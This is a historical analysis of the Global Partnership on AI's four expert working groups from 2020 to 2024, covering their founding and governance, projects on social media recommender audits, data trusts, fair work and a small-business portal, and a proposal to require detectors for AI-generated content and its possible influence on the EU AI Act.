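# The Global Partnership on AI's expert working groups, 2020–2024: what they produced and what became of them

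## How GPAI and its four expert groups were set up, 2018–2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an international body that fourteen countries and the European Union founded in June 2020 to guide the responsible development and use of AI. Member governments steered it through a Council. Volunteer experts, about 150 by 2023, did the substantive work in four standing working groups: Responsible AI, Data Governance, Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based intergovernmental organisation that had housed its Secretariat from the start.

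### The Canadian and French plan

Canada and France took the first step on 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Quebec. Their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" of government experts and outside specialists that would work independently, with the support of a small permanent staff. By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). The Prime Minister of Canada published a broad mandate for the panel, which would write reports and assessments at its members' request and analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development". According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. An undated French government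 draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, would have had participating countries commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

The United States took part when G7 digital ministers discussed the panel in Paris on 15 May 2019, but the G7's *Chair's Summary* does not list it among the interested parties, which were Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union. White House officials feared that the group would damage American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), although it would have no power to regulate anyone. On 16 May, Canada and France released a declaration of shared values for discussion and promised a formal launch at the Biarritz summit that August, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to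 support responsible use* (2019).

In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, along with "other related initiatives". They did not launch it in Biarritz.

That wording also helps to date the change of name. The G7 leaders were already using the new name in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined, so Brookings has the order of events wrong when it attributes the change to American membership. It says the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change, which may well be the right motive if Canada and France dropped "panel" in the hope of winning the Americans over. Brookings also puts the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, in 2017 and 2018. The science ministers of the G7 (2020) dated them to 2018 and 2019 in their declaration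 of 28 May 2020, and so did the OECD (2020) when GPAI started work.

The United States seems to have joined because of concern about China and because of the OECD's role in GPAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Daily Excelsior). President Macron had announced in October 2019 that GPAI would have a secretariat at the OECD, a centre of expertise in Paris and another in Montreal (*Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore). Officials involved in the negotiations said that the United States moved towards joining only in spring 2020, once the OECD's role was clear. The article reporting their account, available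 on the website of the American think tank ITIF (2020), also quotes ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, who thought the government had decided it was better "inside the tent".

The G7 science ministers agreed on 28 May to launch GPAI, with the response to COVID-19 among its first concerns. On 15 June the founders issued the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2020). The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They committed themselves to the values of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, known as the OECD AI Principles, and gave GPAI the task of bridging "the gap between theory and practice". The statement dropped the 2018 language about guiding policy, but experts and governments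 would continue to disagree about whether guiding policy was still part of GPAI's job.

### Who decided, who worked and who paid

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes how powers were divided before the rules changed in November 2022. The Council, made up of ministers or deputy ministers from every member, set the strategic direction, admitted new members by a two-thirds majority and had the final say on everything else. Below it, a Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives drew up work plans and established working groups. All the experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG), which elected its own chair each year and met at least once a year, at the GPAI summit.

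The Secretariat served the two governing bodies, the Council and the Steering Committee. It was based at the OECD in Paris, where the founders hoped it would link GPAI's technical work to the OECD's policy work. The OECD was a permanent observer and could send experts to the working groups, but GPAI remained a separate entity.

Two centres of expertise organised the experts' meetings and gave administrative and research help to their projects. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA (the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), was assigned the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups. The Paris centre, run by Inria, the French national institute for digital science, was assigned the Future of Work group and the Innovation and Commercialization group. Two founding countries therefore housed the support staff for all four groups, an arrangement that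 later drew criticism.

Funding was divided in the same way. Members paid for the Secretariat mainly through voluntary contributions, and some lent staff instead. Governments other than Canada's and France's could not easily contribute to the two centres' budgets because, as Brookings points out, giving money to another government is nearly impossible. To attract members, the founders had also indicated that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The 2022 revision asked members to fund the Secretariat in equal shares and provided for a common pool of seed money for projects, but the centres still had to find their own funding.

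### The four mandates and the experts

The Responsible AI group had the widest brief, which was to foster the responsible development, use and governance of "human-centered" AI systems, in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Its chairs were Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning researcher, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University. In July 2020 the group also took on a subgroup on AI and pandemic response at the invitation of a GPAI task force.

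Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute and Maja Bogataj Jančič of Slovenia's Intellectual Property Institute led the Data Governance group. According to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), the group was to gather evidence, shape research and run applied projects so that people collect, use, share, archive and delete data for AI in ways consistent with human rights. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA and Jean-François Gagné, the founder of Element AI, chaired the Innovation and Commercialization group. Its members were to recommend practical tools and methods that companies and research organisations could use to collaborate across borders and turn research into products, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020).

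The founding statement gives the Future of Work group a title but no brief. The closest thing to one in GPAI's founding values is the OECD principle on labour markets, under which governments should equip people with skills, support workers displaced by AI and promote the responsible use of AI at work.

In 2020 governments chose nearly all the experts. The members of the Responsible AI group, for instance, were nominated by the fifteen founders or recommended by UNESCO. In 2021 GPAI also began to accept people who nominated themselves, and it admitted fifteen that year. These candidates sent a CV and a statement of interest to the centres, which ran a competition. The Steering Committee then chose among them, and the Council approved the choice. All experts served for three years as individuals, not as representatives of a country or an employer. The work was unpaid and took six to eight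 hours a month, and experts paid for their own travel unless their government or organisation covered it.

The result leaned towards the universities. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) counted 30 members in the Responsible AI group, 63% of them academics and 40% women. They included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Three years later, in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), the make-up of the MEG as a whole looked like this:

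| Background of MEG experts, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Science | 56% |
| Industry | 21% |
| Civil society | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Government institutions | 6% |
| Trade unions | 2% |

Women made up 33% of the 150-person body. Trade unionists made up 2%, or about three people, which is few for an organisation with a standing group on the future of work. GPAI conceded that it needed more countries, especially poorer ones.

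### One project, from idea to publication

The Responsible AI group began its first project before GPAI had established procedures for such work. The group first met, by video, on 31 July 2020. On 25 August its members decided to commission a review of existing initiatives on responsible AI, so that they could find gaps without repeating what others were doing. In September they issued a public call for a consultant, and nine volunteers from the group formed a committee, separate from GPAI's own Steering Committee, to judge the bids. Nine proposals arrived, and after two rounds of evaluation the volunteers chose The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, on 28 September.

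The Future Society had eight weeks to produce the report. It presented the scope to the full group on 5 October and a draft on 27 October, then held three sessions in early November, in different time zones so that members everywhere could object. It also collected more than 400 comments on its online drafts. It delivered the report to CEIMIA on 23 November. The group's published timeline lists no government approval of the text, and the Council could hardly have approved it by then, since it first met on 4 December.

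Later projects followed a more formal process, and by 2021 the Steering Committee was drawing up work plans under the Council's direction. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) describes the process most fully, but it is the November 2022 revision, so not every detail will hold for the earliest projects. Each year the working groups proposed projects to the Steering Committee, which combined them into a single work plan, consulting the group concerned about any changes it wanted. Officials from all the member governments then approved the plan in the Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote if anyone objected. The working group chose at least three experts to lead each project. Projects could receive money or in-kind help from the common pool, or from individual members and outside contributors through the centres. The centres had to give notice of any outside collaboration that involved significant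 funds or support, and a single member could stop it by objecting.

Governments had much less control over the results. The experts sent working drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, but only the project leads approved the final text, and the working group's experts were solely responsible for it. The MEG reviewed the text, and ministers would then "welcome" and discuss it. Ministers could issue their own recommendations based on the work but did not have to.

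A recommendation in a GPAI report did not, by itself, mean that member governments had agreed to it. The Responsible AI report of 2020 has a notice in its opening pages that it reflects "the personal opinions of GPAI experts" and not necessarily the views of their organisations, GPAI, the OECD or the members of either. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) has the same notice, and the MEG's annual report for 2023 has a very similar one.

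### The first reports, December 2020

Canada hosted the first summit, nominally in Montreal but online because of the pandemic. Trudeau and Macron opened the Council's meeting on 4 December, and UNESCO joined the OECD as an observer, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The working groups, then about five months old, brought mostly preliminary work: reports on their mandates and plans, a first framework for data governance from Tennison and Bogataj Jančič's group, and the survey the Responsible AI group had commissioned.

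The survey was the most substantial of these. The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020) catalogues 214 initiatives under three headings: ethical frameworks, governance mechanisms, and applied projects for social good. The list is not meant to be complete. The Future Society then assessed 30 of the initiatives more closely, judging how far each could help GPAI meet its objectives, how effective and representative it was, how well it fitted the OECD AI Principles and the UN goals, and whether it could spread to other regions and sectors. The 30 are varied, and include the OECD Recommendation itself, New Zealand's algorithm charter for public agencies, and Open Kinyarwanda, a project named after Rwanda's national language.

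The Future Society found that many initiatives had no clear way to measure their progress, or even a clear account of how they were supposed to have an effect. Many had also struggled to gather views from a representative range of people. The Future Society made nine recommendations in four areas, calling on GPAI to focus on the most pressing global problems, design its initiatives for impact, strengthen cooperation among the people already working on responsible AI, and promote diversity and inclusion.

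Bengio and Chatila's group immediately acted on part of this. It announced five internal committees, on drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, the governance of social media, and methods of governing AI in general. The last could look at certification and audits of AI systems. In its own report, the group called three of the four areas "especially pertinent". The fourth was impact, where The Future Society had recommended a common measurement system for GPAI governments and a method for assessing what responsible-AI work achieves.

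## The projects begun in 2020–2022 and what came of them

Two years after The Future Society's advice on measurement, the experts published their first joint review of all the projects, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. The report defined impact broadly, counting whatever a project had delivered and its contributions to GPAI's own priorities and the UN goals. A project could do well on all of these without anybody outside GPAI using the result, so the report is a much better guide to what the groups produced than to what became of it.

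Experts presented the first full round of projects at a hybrid summit in Paris in November 2021. They presented the next round in Tokyo in November 2022, at the first summit held entirely in person, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report*. In OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025), the group describes a three-year pattern in its projects: defining the problem in 2021, going deeper in 2022, then finding partners and putting the work into practice in 2023, which proved the hardest step.

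### Responsible AI: an experiment inside social media companies

The Responsible AI group had grown from 30 experts to 64 by 2022. GPAI's *Responsible AI WG Report* (2021) describes one of the projects the group took to Paris, which concerned social media and harmful content and used New Zealand as the test case. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa later led the project.

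A recommender system selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. It learns from what the user clicks on, likes or ignores, but the user can only react to posts it has already chosen. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, argued that this loop could push people into narrower and narrower kinds of content. Users also have a slight tendency to share posts that are false, angry or hostile to political opponents, so the narrowing might lead towards extremism. The argument was based on theory and simulations, and it was still unclear whether it held for real users.

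Research from outside the companies had produced contradictory results. In one study, automated accounts that started on YouTube's "alt-lite" channels sometimes reached "alt-right" ones by following recommendations. In another, based on YouTube's public data, recommendations tended to lead away from extreme channels. Neither study provides much evidence about real users, because the automated accounts had hardly any viewing history and the public data described what YouTube would recommend to an anonymous user with none. Measuring a recommender system's effects requires changing it for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which only the company can do.

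Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the system and measure how each group behaves, usually to see which version keeps people on the platform. Knott and colleagues wanted companies to also measure users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content in these tests. They chose that category because companies and governments were already cooperating on it.

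Twitter set a precedent in 2021. It had kept some users on a reverse-chronological feed since 2016, and it released a comparison of over 11 million of them with over 46 million users whose feeds its algorithm curated. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, took this as evidence that a company could publish such results safely. The algorithm amplified every category of political content in every country studied, often more than doubling users' chance of seeing it. But it generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones, which counts against the simplest version of the radicalisation worry. Knott and colleagues replied that a small minority of users drifting towards extremes would barely affect an average, so they wanted to look separately at people who already read extreme material.

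Their study would start with a design phase, in which outside researchers would sign a non-disclosure agreement and settle the exact question, method and cost with the company's engineers. The company's lawyers would check that the plan protected users' privacy and the company's trade secrets, and its management would have to approve the plan. Both sides would then register the hypothesis and method in advance, so that the company could not report only the results it liked. Engineers would run the study while "embedded" outside researchers checked that they followed the plan. Finally, the two sides would write a scientific paper together.

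Platforms delete terrorist content as soon as they identify it, so users in a live experiment have little of it to react to. Logs from an old A/B test might help, because they can include users' reactions to posts that the platform identified as terrorist content only later. Researchers could also measure engagement with related material, such as hate speech.

The public would see averages for very large groups, which could show, for example, whether people with one version of the feed engaged with more hate speech than people with another. The paper would not disclose any individual's data or the algorithm's inner workings, nor would it recommend changes to the algorithm. Even with these limits, the scheme depended on a company agreeing to it, and possibly on its managers approving the form of the paper.

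### What happened to the social media proposal

Knott took the idea to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded to share information about terrorist material. In July 2022 one of its working groups included the GPAI study among three possible pilots. The other two would have used simulated users and audited the effects of content moderation. The group's members came from two big technology companies, several governments, citizens' groups and universities. They questioned whether users' acceptance of the terms of service counted as consent to the GPAI study, whether the embedded researchers would see private data, and whether software built for testing product improvements could measure this kind of behaviour. They accepted that the published averages would pose little risk to privacy.

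No company engineers belonged to the group, so its technical questions had to go through intermediaries. The group recommended that GIFCT arrange meetings with individual companies, but in November 2022 Knott and colleagues were still waiting and knew of none. GPAI nevertheless reported that the project had "successfully pushed for the implementation of pilot projects" at GIFCT and the Christchurch Call, although at GIFCT it had got no further than the recommendation to hold meetings.

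The Christchurch Call went further. Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron had launched it in May 2019, two months after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, and by 2022 it brought together 58 governments and 12 technology companies. The New Zealand government put the GPAI team in touch with Twitter, which informally offered to run the study using the same method as its earlier one. Twitter wanted to combine the study with a trial of software that the earlier one had not needed. The software, from the open-source community OpenMined, lets outsiders query a company's data without receiving a copy. Knott and colleagues were willing but worried about delay.

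In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, called the work "a key building block" for research into how algorithms amplify content (RNZ, 2022). Microsoft said the partners would begin with a pilot as a "proof of function". Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter was then announced as Knott and colleagues were sending their report to press.

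The initiative led to audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, outside researchers studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms handle suggestive videos. They found that a tenth of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The first phase had ended by 2025, when OpenMined described it in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

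These audits are good evidence for part of the GPAI experts' argument, that outsiders can examine a platform's recommendations without exposing its users. They did not settle whether recommender systems move people towards terrorist content. None of the four people who wrote the technical report had co-written GPAI's proposals, and OpenMined mentions neither GPAI nor Twitter in its account, so it's hard to say how much the GPAI project influenced the audits.

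The GPAI team had meanwhile taken up work on AI-generated content and hate speech. In GPAI's *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2024), the team also asked the EU to let independent researchers run A/B tests on the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, with users protected much as participants in medical trials are. The EU's detailed rules on data access took effect on 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025).

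Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues explain in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025) that these rules let researchers request data that platforms do not publish, including users' personalised recommendation histories. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, and a national regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. That deals with the dependence on platforms' goodwill that had held up GPAI's proposal. However, the rules do not give researchers the stronger right to have a company run a new experiment. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects, and Seiling and colleagues expected platforms to continue cooperating poorly. If a platform has kept the logs of an old A/B test, requesting them might be the closest researchers can get to the study that Knott and colleagues had in mind.

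### Data Governance: data trusts

In a data trust, people pool data about themselves, or their legal rights over it, and appoint trustees to negotiate with whoever wants to use it. The trustees have a duty to act in the members' interests. One person has very little say over what a company or ministry does with their records, and the idea is that a large group with a negotiator would have more.

The Data Governance group began with a review, published in November 2021, of how people had designed data trusts and which laws could support them. It then considered three situations in which a trust might help with the effects of climate change or the response to it: cycling in London, smallholder farming in India and climate migration in Peru. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* dates the resulting report to March 2022.

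A trust would serve a different purpose in each place. London's cyclists could offer planners a record of where they ride, on condition that nobody used it to track individuals. Indian smallholders would bargain over commercially valuable data about their land and crops. In Peru the trustees would have to be far more cautious, because others could use data on displaced people's movements to harm them.

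GPAI credited the project with showing "the feasibility and benefits of data institutions in real-world scenarios", but the only achievements it listed were the review and an exploration of possible uses and strategies. It did not report a working trust in London, India or Peru.

The follow-up took the migration case to the Lake Chad Basin in Africa, where the experts planned to work with local organisations and communities. In October 2023 they published a pilot study of the data available on climate migration in Cameroon. AI can help predict where extreme weather will displace people, but the people concerned have little say in how others collect and use the data, and the experts proposed a way to include them. That month they also published the Trustworthy Data Institutional Framework, a tool for comparing an organisation's handling of data with a community's own idea of trustworthiness.

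The UK provided C$3.3 million for work on data trusts and data justice, according to CEIMIA. But none of the three projects that the OECD lists for the Data Governance group in 2024 was about data trusts, and the work on Lake Chad seems to have ended with the study and the framework.

### Future of Work: ten principles for fair work

By 2022 there were many general statements about AI ethics, but no agreed standard for the working conditions of people who work alongside AI. The Future of Work group tried to write one in its *AI for Fair Work* report, which contains ten principles and a process for putting each into practice.

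The experts started from the OECD AI Principles and worked out what the principles would mean for working conditions. They developed the text through "tripartite consultation", which in labour policy normally means talks between governments, employers and unions. The unions' part was particularly important because GPAI had few trade unionists among its own experts.

The first principle is to guarantee fair work, and the fourth is to strive for equity, which includes removing sources of discrimination against women. The seventh is to protect the right to a safe and healthy workplace when an employer introduces AI, and the eighth is for employers to create "future-proof" jobs. These principles were too broad to judge an employer by, so the group turned to Fairwork, a research organisation that scores companies on working conditions. Experts would use Fairwork's method to rate workplaces against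 the GPAI principles and could repeat the ratings later with more people involved.

At the time of GPAI's 2022 review, the group was still planning to follow one partner organisation closely as it adopted the principles, and then to publish a second report on putting them into practice. GPAI did not name the partner, and there was no evidence yet that the principles had changed anything for workers.

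The group was also building an "AI living lab", a website where workers could try out AI applications and companies could experiment with them virtually before introducing them. A team of students from India worked on a first version for the Tokyo summit.

### Innovation and Commercialization: a portal for small firms

According to GPAI, small and medium-sized firms, non-profits and publicly funded institutions together typically employ 80% of a country's workforce. Many lack the money, skills or data to adopt AI. The Innovation and Commercialization group developed a website, with technical support from the national programme AI Singapore, to guide firms from their first interest in AI to finding a supplier.

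A firm could start by reading about others that had used AI successfully. It could then measure its readiness with an index called AIMIND, which would also identify critical issues, including ethical ones. After that, it could search for uses of AI that suited its business and ask the portal to match it with a supplier.

A separate index for suppliers, SPMIND, assessed their ethics and governance, among other things, and whether they controlled their AI systems from end to end. Only suppliers that were mature enough could appear on the portal. This was probably the cleverest part of the design, because it gave suppliers a commercial reason to take ethics seriously, provided somebody checked their answers.

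France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal in the field. GPAI reported the tests, but not how many firms took part or whether any adopted AI afterwards. Its review lists greater maturity and wider adoption only as hoped-for long-term outcomes. The group offered the software to other governments, which could put their own names on it, and started on a version for agriculture. It is unclear whether any government still runs the portal.

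### The other projects

The accounts of the remaining projects come from GPAI, the OECD and CEIMIA, which all took part in the work. The publication dates are reliable enough, and the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists most of the later reports on climate and health, but claims about how the work was used need more caution.

| Project | Main output | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and biodiversity roadmaps | Recommendations on climate (2021) and biodiversity (2022); guidance on preparing the electricity sector for AI (2022) | The UK gave C$2.1 million over three years for a net-zero database, according to CEIMIA; GPAI also announced a transport project with the city of Toulouse |
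| AI's environmental footprint | Report on measuring the effects of AI computing and applications (2022) | The OECD produced it jointly with GPAI |
| Pandemic modelling | Catalogue of promising AI projects (2022); combined model of COVID-19's spread and economic effects (2023); case studies (2024) | Five modelling initiatives began working with the experts; the OECD names no government that used the model |
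| Drug discovery | Policy recommendations (2021); further call to action (2022) | The experts outlined an international initiative on antibiotics and other drugs, but had yet to secure funding in 2022 |
| Data justice | Guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities (2022); a practical "canvas" (2024) | Twelve partner organisations in Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania ran consultations for the project |
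| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Demonstration using data from past pandemics (2023) | Singapore took part and contributed C$1.5 million, according to CEIMIA |
| AI in the workplace | 140 cases from more than 15 countries, many of them collected by students | The group used them in its other projects |
| Intellectual property | Elementary guide for start-ups and small firms; preliminary report on standard data-sharing agreements | GPAI names none |

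The project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for analysing data without exposing the records, came closest to the three-year pattern. In 2022 the experts chose two uses to demonstrate, pandemics and sustainable transport, and found a partner in Singapore. A year later they published the pandemic demonstration, carried out with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its Digital Trust Centre. It showed how organisations might share pandemic data confidentially, but CEIMIA itself calls it "introductory". The demonstration used data from past outbreaks, and more work would be needed to turn it into a system that health ministries use in a new outbreak.

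The drug discovery project stalled much earlier. The experts wanted to bring AI specialists into research on antibiotics and other medicines that the market neglects, but in 2022 they still had to find the specialists, work out what would motivate them to take part, and raise the money. The OECD lists no publication from the project after October 2022.

Funding is the best available sign that governments valued the projects. By March 2024 CEIMIA had put more than C$3.5 million of seed funding into 28 projects, some of which were its own rather than GPAI's, and had attracted over C$7.7 million from other sources, mostly the UK and Singapore. GPAI had 29 members by then, and its experts had asked them in 2022 to start adopting individual projects.

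## The response to generative AI and the last work plan, 2023–2024

GPAI's experts had just presented their 2022 projects in Tokyo when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. American officials soon asked Inma Martinez, who chaired the Multistakeholder Experts Group, for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the problems GPAI was already working on. In January 2023 Martinez called together the working groups' co-chairs and the support centres. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), Martinez proposed a "town hall", a type of meeting start-ups use to discuss problems without regard to rank.

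The town hall took place on 15 May. Governments wanted to know which risks existing regulation missed, who should be liable when a system causes harm, how copyright and data protection law applied, and how people could tell AI-generated content from human work. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers more resources to build AI, so that not all development would be commercial. GPAI's account of the day is mostly a list of questions, and it mentions no written analysis like the one the Americans had requested.

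The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks about generative AI and other advanced systems, which GPAI was to support with practical projects. GPAI presented the agreement as a result of the town hall. That seems unlikely, because the summit began only four days later and officials usually prepare such agreements well in advance.

On 9 October GPAI's experts told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto how their work addressed the G7's concerns. Martinez counted 18 "solutions" to ten areas of concern. GPAI also delivered 18 projects that year, so the list may largely have been its existing projects relabelled. Martinez acknowledged that some of the work had begun before the G7 asked for it. The OECD says the social media team's work influenced the Hiroshima process, but does not explain how.

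### The Montreal workshop and the New Delhi summit

Officials and experts met again in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023, this time to design projects together. GPAI had planned three tracks, on governing generative AI, limiting its harmful effects, and climate change. Too few people were interested in the climate track, so the organisers cancelled it, even though climate change was one of GPAI's four official priorities.

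The participants agreed on the most important problems before proposing solutions, and produced 44 ideas in two days. GPAI counted 80 participants from 18 countries. CEIMIA reports nearly 110, including 59 government representatives and 19 GPAI experts. Those two groups total 78, close to GPAI's 80, so GPAI probably left out guests and staff.

Five ideas went into the work plan for 2024:

- coordinating access to computing power
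- a "GPAI Academy" offering short educational videos
- audits of whether AI developers follow safety codes
- a collaboration space
- a project on using AI against climate risks, despite the fate of the climate track

The experts took the plan to the New Delhi summit in December 2023, where new projects needed the Council's approval. That month, member countries also appointed a third support centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to help with work on generative AI.

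### A detector for every leading model

The boldest response to ChatGPT came from Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi's social media team, which was still looking for a company to run its study of recommender systems. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, July 2023) proposed making a detection mechanism a new legal condition for releasing the most advanced AI models. Its 16 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

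The proposal covered foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, a company would have to demonstrate a reliable way of distinguishing the model's output from other content. It would then have to give the public a free tool for checking whether the model had generated all or part of a piece of content.

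Existing and draft laws already required some chatbots to identify themselves, and the EU's draft AI Act required people to label deepfakes. But a chatbot's label disappears when somebody copies its text elsewhere, and people who want to deceive others won't add one. With a detector, readers would not have to rely on the honesty of whoever passed the content on.

Teachers could use such a tool to check students' work, and social media companies could use it to find disinformation campaigns. AI companies could use it to keep machine-written text out of their training data, because that text can make later models worse. Knott and colleagues also argued that people have a right to know whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading. They later preferred a more modest argument based on food labels. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but in some situations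 their need for the information justifies a labeling rule.

The detector could check for a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in everything the model generates, or for statistical features typical of machine-written text. A company could also keep a private log of the model's output and have the detector search it for matches, as plagiarism software does.

Knott and colleagues pointed to the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages between February and November 2019 while it studied possible misuse with outside partners. People were bad at recognising GPT-2's writing. Software did better, identifying passages of around 200 words with about 95% accuracy, but its accuracy was as low as 74% on text from versions adapted to a particular subject. OpenAI did not formally require a reliable detector before release, and it was unsure whether detection would remain possible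 as models improved.

Even a detector with 95% accuracy could cause trouble in a school. If it were equally accurate on human-written and machine-written text, a teacher who checked 200 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students.

Companies racing to release new models also have little reason to wait for a detector. Knott and colleagues therefore wanted an international agreement, and cited nuclear safety and the ban on human cloning as examples of countries cooperating on a technology. They hoped a common rule would make companies compete to build better detectors.

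### Paraphrasing, false alarms and open models

The easiest way to evade a detector is to have another program rewrite the text. This can destroy a watermark, but a search of the company's log may still find a passage with the same meaning. Knott and colleagues considered logs more resistant to paraphrasing, though they expected attackers to eventually evade them too. They wanted each company to show that its detector worked against the evasion methods in use at the time. They also suggested limiting how often people could query the detector, which would make it harder to keep rewriting a text until it passed.

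The July report left open how accurate a detector would have to be. The team later argued that the law should not fix acceptable error rates, because those rates might have to change with the technology. Evaluators would test each detector on human and AI-generated content that had not been used to train it. The detector could give a probability instead of a verdict, and give no result for very short texts. That would reduce false accusations, but a school would still have to decide how high a probability justified punishing a student.

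Open models are harder to deal with because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can run it on their own computers. The developer can't log what these users generate, and users may be able to remove the code that adds a watermark. The team argued that most open models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require everyone who modifies them to keep the detection features. It accepted that malicious groups would ignore this requirement.

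By January 2025 the team wanted stronger measures. In *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, published on the OECD's website, it sided with researchers who caution against open weights and called for restricting the spread of the most advanced generative systems. This would make the rule easier to enforce, but it has a serious drawback, because governments would be restricting useful models partly to make their output easier to identify.

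The article also gave new evidence that detection could work. TrueMedia, a company that checked political images during the 2024 US election campaign, had reported around 90% accuracy. Google DeepMind had tested a text watermark on some output from its Gemini system and detected up to 95% of the marked text. The 95% figure does not include false alarms, which matter most to someone wrongly accused of using AI.

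A report about OpenAI provides a better argument for legislation. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cited a Wall Street Journal article, which reported that the company had had a detector for ChatGPT's text for two years and that it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if its text became detectable and a rival's did not. If the article is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold a working detector, and a rule binding every company would have removed much of that reason.

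### Did the proposal shape the EU AI Act?

The team's 2025 article states that its argument "was incorporated into the EU's AI Act", and the OECD calls the work influential in the Act's development. Martinez had made a similar claim in November 2023, before the EU agreed on the final text.

The July report by Knott and colleagues quotes a European Parliament amendment under which generative models should be transparent about the fact that AI produced their content. The report therefore cannot have been the source of that amendment, although the experts may have spoken to legislators earlier. Two of the Parliament's committees approved a negotiating position on 11 May 2023, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June.

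The proposal could still have affected the final negotiations. Article 50(2), the part of the Act that deals with detection, resembles it in some ways:

| | GPAI experts' proposal, July 2023 | AI Act, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of new state-of-the-art foundation models | Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text |
| Main duty | Demonstrate a reliable detector before release | Mark output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable |
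| Public access | A free detection tool for everyone | No such requirement |
| Standard | High reliability against current methods of evasion | Effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost |
| Exemptions | None specified | Standard editing, minor changes and some law enforcement uses |

Both the proposal and the EU's rules make the companies behind the generators responsible for detection. But the EU left out the most distinctive parts of the proposal, the demonstration before release and the free public tool, so it would be an overstatement to say the EU incorporated the proposal.

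The best textual evidence of the GPAI team's influence is in Recital 133, which explains the purpose of the duty and lists logging among the possible methods. The team had promoted logging, which had received less attention than watermarking. However, it had taken the idea from other researchers, whose work legislators could have found for themselves.

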